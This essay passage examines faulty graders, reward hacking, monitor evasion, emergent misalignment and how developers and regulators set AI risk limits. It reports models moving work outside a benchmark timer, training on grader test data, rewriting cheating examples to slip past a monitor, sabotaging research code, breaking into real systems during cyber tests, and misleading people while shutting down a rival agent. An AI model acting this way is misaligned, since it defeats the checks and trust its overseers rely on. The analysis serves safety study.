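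The other mistake added about 150,000 transcripts to the new model's training data. They came from an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers had invented a chicken company, Jones Foods. The transcripts had been published, but they entered the training data without the text explaining that the company was fictional. The model sometimes referred to Jones Foods as if it had a say in the model's training, and further training removed most of this habit but not all of it. Anthropic could also no longer trust its tests based on that experiment, because the model had already seen the material.

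Testers caught both mistakes because the models did something strange, but a later error had no such obvious symptom. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Developers try not to score this text in training because a model might learn to make its reasoning look innocent instead of learning to behave. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error let the scoring code read the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Two earlier models had the same problem.

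Nobody knows how much this error mattered. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that it was not using a private code. But in a test of whether models can carry out a secret task unnoticed, it succeeded 3.8% of the time when its written reasoning was long, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error had some effect on such abilities.

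*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that somebody who knew what to look for would probably have caught the error by reading 100 random samples of what the scoring code received. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. But an earlier error of the same type affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and the same check would miss that about 99 times in 100. Redwood also proposes an automatic test, in which a program changes only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes. It estimates that a reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

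It also concedes that Anthropic's argument that the model was safe did not depend much on reading its reasoning. That is the main reason the error was tolerable. A developer whose safety case relied on the chain of thought would have lost part of its evidence without knowing it.

### Why a faulty grader is worse than a random fault

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early example of what a bug in the score can do. People rated the model's text continuations, and training favoured those that people would rate highly. Then an edit to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people would rate lowest.

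Reversing the training score would normally have produced gibberish. The score was, in effect, the reward minus a penalty for straying from ordinary language, so reversing all of it gives −reward + penalty, which favours straying. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, giving −reward − penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English while it was trained towards the worst possible rating. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

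The bug's effect was so obvious that it wasted little more than a training run. The same project had a subtler fault in its grading rather than its code. OpenAI told raters comparing summaries to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are quick to check, and the raters apparently favoured them. The model learned to build its summaries of news articles almost entirely from copied sentences. Raters strongly preferred these to summaries written by people, but the researchers disagreed.

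A small calculation shows why such faults differ from random ones. Suppose a model is learning to program and its honest answers pass the grader 30% of the time. The grader also passes any answer that uses a certain trick, whether or not the program works, and the model starts out using the trick once in 10,000 attempts. If each approach becomes more common in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of the model using the trick grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, per round of training. A grader that wrongly passes one answer in 10,000 purely by chance would not favor any particular approach in this way.

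| Rounds of training | Answers that a random fault affects | Answers that use the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 94% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 99.5% |

Training doesn't make the random fault more common, because no kind of answer gains from it. Even a grader that reverses 10% of its verdicts at random does limited damage. It passes 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones, so training still favours right answers. Real training is messier than this model, and honest answers would improve too, but the trick keeps its advantage until honest answers pass every time.

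A tester who examined the model before training would have correctly reported that it misused the grader once in 10,000 attempts, but that figure would have been useless a dozen rounds later. Searching for good answers can also make the figure misleading, even without training. If a system writes 10,000 answers to a problem and submits one that passes, the chance that at least one of them misuses the grader is about 63%.

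Recent models find flaws like this in practice. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, describes two cases from tests of how well the model does AI research. One task was to speed up a training program. The model found a function that ran outside the timed part and moved the work there, so the timer missed almost all of it. An honest programmer could have used that timer for years without the gap mattering. In a forecasting task, the model found the grader's test data and trained its forecaster on it.

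Anthropic looks for such flaws before training, and for this model it found and fixed many but missed others. It also monitors what models do during training. When the company tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic examples of cheating, the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. It did not reliably detect one example in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that another model, acting as grader, accepted it. The company then had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable examples to make them less obvious. None fell below the alarm threshold after a single attempt, but about 40% did with up to ten rounds of feedback from the monitor.

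Penalising whatever the monitor catches would therefore be risky. If a monitor recognises 90 out of 100 kinds of cheating, penalties discourage those 90, and training can then favour the ten it misses. Anthropic says it does not train directly against its monitors, and that when it finds cheating it tries to correct the faulty task or score that allowed it. That seems the right policy, although it depends on somebody finding the root cause.

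A bug in the scaffold can be of the same kind if it loosens a limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concerns three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A wrong setting in an outside party's test environment had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off their safeguards against hacking for the tests. Engineers can correct such a setting in minutes, but the correction does not undo a break-in. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The same wrong setting around a program that adds up invoices would probably have done no harm.

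Permissions and network limits are therefore among the parts most worth proving correct. If the model is idle, hitting a gap in them may be as unlikely as the clinic having a list of a billion entries, but it is more likely if the model tries one route after another until something works.

### Do small errors in an AI's goals shrink or grow?

If a faulty grader leaves a model with slightly wrong goals, the damage depends on what happens to those goals later. In his argument about long chains of self-modification, Yudkowsky assumes that corrupted goals stay corrupted. Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that they might improve, provided the AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and helps them do so.

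Suppose an AI assistant misjudges how much risk its owner will take with her savings. If it is corrigible, it explains its plans, she objects, and the mistake shrinks. It might also help her repair a flaw in its corrigibility, because she would want that fixed. Christiano described corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom wherever it is released. Developers could then tolerate some errors in an AI's goals, as long as it started inside the basin and nothing knocked it out.

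Suppose, in a toy model, that *x* measures how far an AI is from being fully corrigible and that each round of correction changes *x* to *x*²/0.2. An AI that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.05, then 0.0125, then less than 0.001. One that starts at 0.25 goes to 0.31, then 0.49, then 1.19. Under the same rule, errors below 0.2 shrink and errors above it grow. Nobody has measured *x* for a real system or knows where its threshold would be.

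Yudkowsky doubts that a mostly corrigible AI, one that usually accepts correction and shutdown, would tend to become more corrigible. An AI with almost any goal will do worse at that goal if people change it or switch it off, so it has a reason to resist. Corrigibility would then conflict with the rest of the AI's reasoning, and a more capable AI would be better at finding gaps in its corrigibility.

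He recommends a security mindset, a term that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised. Schneier's example was a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. Most people see a way to get ants, he wrote, but a security expert sees a way to send ants to somebody else. In a 2017 dialogue, Yudkowsky distinguished this mindset from ordinary paranoia, in which designers think of attacks and add a defence against each. An ordinarily paranoid designer might encrypt a password file in case somebody steals it. A designer with a security mindset stores only scrambled versions from which nobody can feasibly recover a good password, so the system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

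For AI, this means choosing a design that never looks for ways round its safeguards over one that has many safeguards. Experience with human attackers partly supports him. One engineer with about 25 years in computer security wrote that skilled testers with enough time and no artificial limits almost always take over the organisation that hired them, and that extra layers of defence mostly delay them. That delay would help less against a much faster attacker.

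Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied in 2023 that computer security is a poor model for AI training, because neural networks usually keep working after small changes to their parts and training has no attacker unless something in it creates one. The evidence on random labels supports him, but the evidence on faulty graders shows how easily training can unintentionally create something that behaves like an attacker.

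Since 2025, experiments have shown that a narrow fault can spread to unrelated behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The trained model then gave malicious answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. Since the code was the same, the effect apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant writing it.

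Later that year, Anthropic's researchers tested whether cheating on graders could have similar effects. They taught a model ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks, which it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its trainers' aims. As a coding agent, it sometimes attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. Because the researchers had first taught the model how to cheat, the experiment is better evidence of what cheating can lead to than of how often models start cheating.

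Safety training on ordinary conversations made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone. Three other measures worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last measure, the model still learned to cheat but did not misbehave more widely.

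The damage was easy to reverse once people knew about it, which gives Christiano's side some support. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model that a narrow fault had spoiled. Anthropic also reports that small changes to its normal training do not easily produce a model with coherent or subtle bad goals, although it ran those experiments on models much less capable than Mythos Preview.

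In all these experiments, however, people did the correcting and knew what they were looking for. The basin argument requires an AI that helps to find its own flaws, and a model that sabotages research into its misbehaviour does the opposite. Developers also learn little from the size of the original fault about which kind of model will result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that the training of its latest models produced hidden misalignment across all situations. The company also relies on its experience with earlier models and on tests of the new ones' behaviour to call the severe form very unlikely.

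Some faults may pass from one model to the next. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, in a chain that goes back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Redwood Research warns that if the accidental scoring taught recent models to disguise their reasoning, successors trained on their transcripts could inherit part of the habit. Engineers fixed the routing bug by correcting the code that assigns requests to servers. But they would have to detect an inherited habit before they could remove it, and the habit would affect the written reasoning they would normally read to detect it.

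## How much risk do AI developers and regulators accept, and how much should they?

Nobody requires a proof of safety before a company runs a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Companies write their own safety frameworks, test each model against them, and argue that the remaining risk is low. Most laws require the risk to be acceptable but don't set a numerical limit.

### How companies decide

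At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Most of them define the point by what the model can do, because testing whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon is easier than estimating how likely an attack is.

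OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "high" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026, after its own tests showed the model had crossed the critical threshold for cybersecurity. So a threshold can change what a company does. But Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. Each company also wrote its own thresholds.

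The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Under it, the company publishes a report on its overall risk every three to six months and needs a "strong argument" that the risk is acceptable. Its chief executive, its board and certain others can veto large advances in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance of safety. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, critics attack the removal of that promise, while chief executive Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

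Anthropic published a pilot version of its risk report in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of a model's own actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report of August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes what changed:

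- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings.** Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low".
- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** It also raised this rating, retroactively, after discovering a gap in its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.
- **AI that automates AI research.** The rating stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had outgrown the company's best tests.

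The misalignment rating rose partly because Claude Mythos 5 behaved badly in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, the model misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent when the two were competing for resources.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment resembles a safety case. The company divides it into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for instance if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

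Words such as "unlikely" and "low" make these claims hard to compare with an engineering target. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything up to a 10% chance, and American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. On either scale, a "very unlikely" catastrophe could be far more probable than aviation allows. Using these words is still more honest than giving a precise number that nobody could defend.

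### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. In May 2026 it examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

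In their October review of the August report's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. This was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

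The reason for the rating matters as much as the rating. METR accepted the rating because the model was too weak to do great harm. Developers have to make that argument again for every stronger model, and at some point it will be false. An argument that the safeguards work could still hold as models become more capable, but METR did not think Anthropic had made that argument well enough.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found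 most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could help competitors, is believable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusion.

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Anthropic has since begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that company policy still determines what such evaluators may see, so they are far less independent than bank examiners.

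Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might undermine human control. Greater access would not solve this problem. An aviation inspector can check a developer's work against a list of 71 objectives, but evaluators of a frontier model have no agreed list, so they must judge the safety argument and the standard for judging it at the same time.

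### Running systems that contain bugs

Amodei disclosed in an essay on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which shows how the company treats ordinary bugs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that, in general, people can never reduce risks to zero but can make them very small.

The figure doesn't separate serious flaws from minor ones. For comparison, Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare used its models to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Amodei considers 18,000 representative of what AI is finding across the industry. According to Birchtree, companies with even higher counts had already passed formal security audits and paid outsiders to look for bugs.

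Anthropic trained and ran powerful models on these systems while the issues were still there, which the strict standard would have forbidden. It searched for flaws, repaired them and carried on, much as Tony Hoare described. It has since become more cautious. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

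A regulator can't infer how many flaws remain from the number fixed, but a second search can help. Suppose one team finds 1,000 flaws, and another team working separately finds 900, of which 600 are on the first list. The second team has found 60% of the first team's flaws. If it finds all kinds of flaws equally well, its 900 are also 60% of the total, so the total is about 1,500. The two teams have found 1,300 between them, so about 200 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Even so, a regulator would learn more from it than from a count of repairs.

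### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to a legal test of tolerable flaws. For "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and medical devices, developers have to reduce the risks until they judge the remainder "acceptable", and their systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for either term. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these rules, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

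The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. If a model poses a "systemic" risk, its developer must also assess and mitigate that risk, among other duties. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published by the EU in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these extra duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

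The Code's rule for accepting risk has three steps:

1. The company defines tiers of risk for each danger, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. It bases them mainly on what a model can do.
2. It compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's abilities and safeguards can fail.
3. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

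A company writes its own risk tiers, so it could meet the Code with lenient ones. However, it has to justify them to the Commission, which can demand information and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. British employers face a similar arrangement under ALARP, but inspectors and courts have applied that rule to factories for decades, while nobody has comparable experience of judging an "acceptable" chance of losing control of an AI.

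American law requires less. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes the largest developers publish and follow a safety framework but does not set the level of risk they may accept. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that several leading companies have also agreed with President Trump to police their own models.

Amodei wants Congress to go further and make compliance compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Under the November plan, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block either. A government agency would set capability thresholds that a model could cross only with matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no values for those thresholds.

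Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts they would have "teeth". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that a company acting in bad faith could write a report that meets the rules and reveals little. Anthropic already has one framework for its own use and a weaker one for SB 53. The criticism applies to any standard based on documents. Aviation partly avoids this problem because the regulator has its own engineers and can refuse to certify an aircraft.

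### Standards for learned components in cars and aircraft

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It adds to the older ISO 26262, which covers parts that break or contain faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that are dangerous even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers set requirements for the training data and check it. They also have to argue in writing that the remaining risk is tolerable, but no single error rate applies to every neural network.

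The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". Its March 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not yet AI that acts without them. Developers must define the system's operating conditions, show that the data represent those conditions, and estimate how well the network will do on inputs it hasn't seen. The aircraft should also detect when conditions fall outside the defined range. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work.

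A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, has been drafting a process for certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It is starting with networks that engineers train in advance and then freeze. A frozen network is hard to inspect, but its test results continue to apply.

A 2025 US National Academies report on machine learning helps explain why this work is slow. Machine-learning researchers usually try to raise average performance on test data, while safety engineers worry about rare situations that may not be in the data. A network that recognises 99.9% of pedestrians would do very well on a benchmark but could still be unacceptable in a car, particularly if the ones it misses are all in wheelchairs. The report calls for research on recognising unfamiliar inputs and for engineers who understand both fields.

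These methods suit a network with a narrow job. Engineers can define the lighting and weather in which a landing camera must work, then collect pictures that cover those conditions. A chatbot's inputs have no such limits, because users may ask it about anything and may try to make it fail. Developers could use learning assurance for a small filter around the chatbot, but they would find it very hard to specify data that represents every conversation with the chatbot itself.

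Aviation, frontier AI and the guaranteed safe AI proposals compare as follows:

| | Aviation software | Frontier AI in 2026 | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Graded by harm?** | Yes, in five levels | Partly, through capability thresholds for a few severe dangers | The specification says which harms to prevent, but there is no scale of severity |
| **Numerical target?** | Yes for the aircraft's systems, down to one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | Usually none, with risk rated in words | Yes, a limit on the chance of breaking the specification |
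| **Kind of evidence** | Traced requirements, reviews and tests | Capability tests, simulated attacks, monitoring and a written argument | A proof or calculated limit, based on a model of the world |
| **Independent assessor?** | Yes, a regulator that can refuse certification | Partly, mostly evaluators who depend on the company for access | A proof checker, but people must audit the world model and specification |
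| **Proof required?** | No, but it can replace some tests | No | At the highest levels, though the definition allows weaker guarantees |

### The case for a numerical limit

Supporters of numerical limits often cite the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Before the test, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

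Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do a similar calculation. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues define the Compton constant as the probability that a race to AGI ends in people losing control of the Earth. They tested weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones in four games where one side tries to deceive or defeat the other, and rated both sides on the chess rating scale. When the supervised system was 400 points stronger, the supervisor succeeded 52% of the time in the best game, a debate, and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. From these results they estimated that the Compton constant exceeds 90%.

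The estimate is based on the assumptions that controlling a very capable AI would resemble these games and that developers would rely on this kind of supervision, so it is weak evidence about the actual chance of disaster. But it shows that part of the problem can be measured, and a company that disagrees with the estimate could publish a better calculation.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, has suggested limiting the risk of extinction to about one in 100 million per year. The leading companies have not shown that their systems meet any such limit. Supporters argue that a numerical limit would force companies to reveal their assumptions, and that the public should set it because the public bears the risk.

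In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose using a risk limit mainly to help choose capability thresholds, because they consider risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases alone. Suppose a government accepts a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that AI helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills a million people. If ten groups a year would try, and a new model would give each a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the yearly chance is about one in 1,000, ten times the limit. The developer therefore needs safeguards that stop at least nine in ten of these groups. Each figure is uncertain, but reviewers can dispute them separately, which they couldn't do if the developer only called the risk "acceptable".

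### What a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means

If running a system once has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die) is 8,000. That is about 23 times the number of people killed in the two 737 MAX crashes.

Yet each person's risk is only one in a million. If people faced that risk every year, it would be at the level below which Britain's Health and Safety Executive asks for little further work. Tests of individual risk treat a million separate one-in-a-million risks of death the same as a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies together.

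Regulators have stricter rules for disasters. The same regulator regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than once in 5,000 years. That is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. If expected deaths stay at that level, the limit for an accident that kills 8 billion people would be one in 800 billion per year. The regulator never intended its rule for extinction, and nobody could demonstrate a figure like that for an AI system. But the calculation shows how much the limit depends on which rule people extend.

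Some philosophers reject the figure of 8,000 because it counts only people alive now. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction prevents all future lives. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, 13 trillion more people would be born over 100,000 years, and a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 13 million lives instead of 8,000. Others reply that nobody is harmed by never being born.

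Other objections don't depend on future people. Expected deaths are a useful guide for an airline because, over many flights, the actual number of deaths is close to the average. But extinction can happen only once, and it would leave no survivors to compensate and nobody to learn from the accident and change the rules. Most of the people facing the risk also never agreed to it.

The sum can also mislead in the other direction. Almost any large project could, by some far-fetched chain of events, have a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity. Multiplied by trillions of future lives, that chance would give an expected loss that outweighs nearly every ordinary benefit. A limit set this way would depend mostly on guesses about remote possibilities.

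### What a delay costs

Opponents of strict limits argue that delaying AI would also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He weighs this against what he calls the recklessness of building AI too fast, and concludes that development should slow but not stop.

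About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and a one-year delay would postpone this benefit by a year, the delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points.

If the chance of extinction is 10%, a year's work on safety would need to remove only about one twenty-seventh of that risk to justify a year's delay. If the chance is one in a million, a year's delay could not be worthwhile on these terms, because removing the whole risk would save 8,000 expected lives, and that many would be lost in about two and a half hours of delay. People who agree about how to value lives can therefore reach opposite conclusions about delay if their probability estimates differ.

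The calculation is crude because it assumes that the benefits would otherwise arrive on time and that nobody else would provide them. It also counts each death equally, although better medicine would often save old people, while extinction would kill children as well. Counting years of life instead would strengthen the case for waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, for people now alive, even a fairly high risk could be worth taking, perhaps with a short pause for safety work once the technology is almost ready.

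Amodei also fears that a pause would let authoritarian governments build the most powerful AI first, a harm that would be very hard to quantify. Some members of Congress reject this kind of trade-off altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

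### How reliable are the probabilities?

The answer in that example changed when the probability went from one in a million to one in ten, and published estimates cover much of that range. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that a safety lead at Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10%. This doesn't contradict the company's rating of "low", which covers only its own models over a few months.

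Surveys don't settle how large the risk is. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for AI in general, but 10% in a different group asked specifically about people failing to control AI. These answers are inconsistent, because the second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while people with excellent forecasting records gave 0.38%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

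Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to precise-looking estimates of catastrophe and recommends examining each path to disaster and the assumptions behind it. This is good advice for designing safeguards, but it doesn't remove the need to estimate a probability, because a company that releases a model is already acting as if the chance of disaster were low enough to accept.

A calculated risk also depends on a method that may be wrong, just as a proof depends on a specification that may be wrong. If a company calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its method is badly flawed and the true risk is 1%, the overall risk is about one in 10,000.

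Compton's number is questionable because the physicists' written analysis gave a safety margin instead of a probability, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, later denied that there had ever been any chance of igniting the atmosphere. The physicists were right that the atmosphere would not ignite. But in 1954 American physicists predicted about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb that released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little. Fallout made islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. Expert estimates can be off by more than a factor of two even when the experts understand the machine far better than anyone understands a large neural network.

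### Will unproved systems win anyway?

Even people who would like proof often doubt that a company could wait for it and stay competitive. Leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese ones six to twelve months behind. A company that spent three years proving properties of its model would probably end up with an obsolete model and lose its customers to a rival. The rival's model would still pose a risk, and the more careful company would have less influence over that risk.

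Company policies already allow for this argument. OpenAI's framework, revised in 2025, lets it relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly and judges that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic's policy distinguishes the total risk its models pose from the risk they add to that already created by other companies.

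The risk a company adds is a poor guide to whether it should continue when every company uses it. Suppose five companies each run an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the total by only about one percentage point, so all five may continue even though each might prefer that they all stop.

Some companies do accept delays for safety. In his reply to critics, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 to strengthen their safeguards, and probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier-advancing model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei concedes that this is much less than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Investors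 limit how much a company can sacrifice for safety on its own, particularly one that has just gone public, as Anthropic did in November.

The market argument is strongest where standards are voluntary. An aircraft maker can't win customers by skipping certification, because airlines are not allowed to fly uncertified aircraft. A law could set a similar requirement for AI without demanding proof of the whole system. For example, it could require proofs only for the permissions and network limits around a model, which would take much less time than proving anything about the weights.

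But enforcement would be harder than in aviation. Regulators can ground every aircraft of one type, as they did with the 737 MAX in 2019. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy and run it without the scaffold the law requires.
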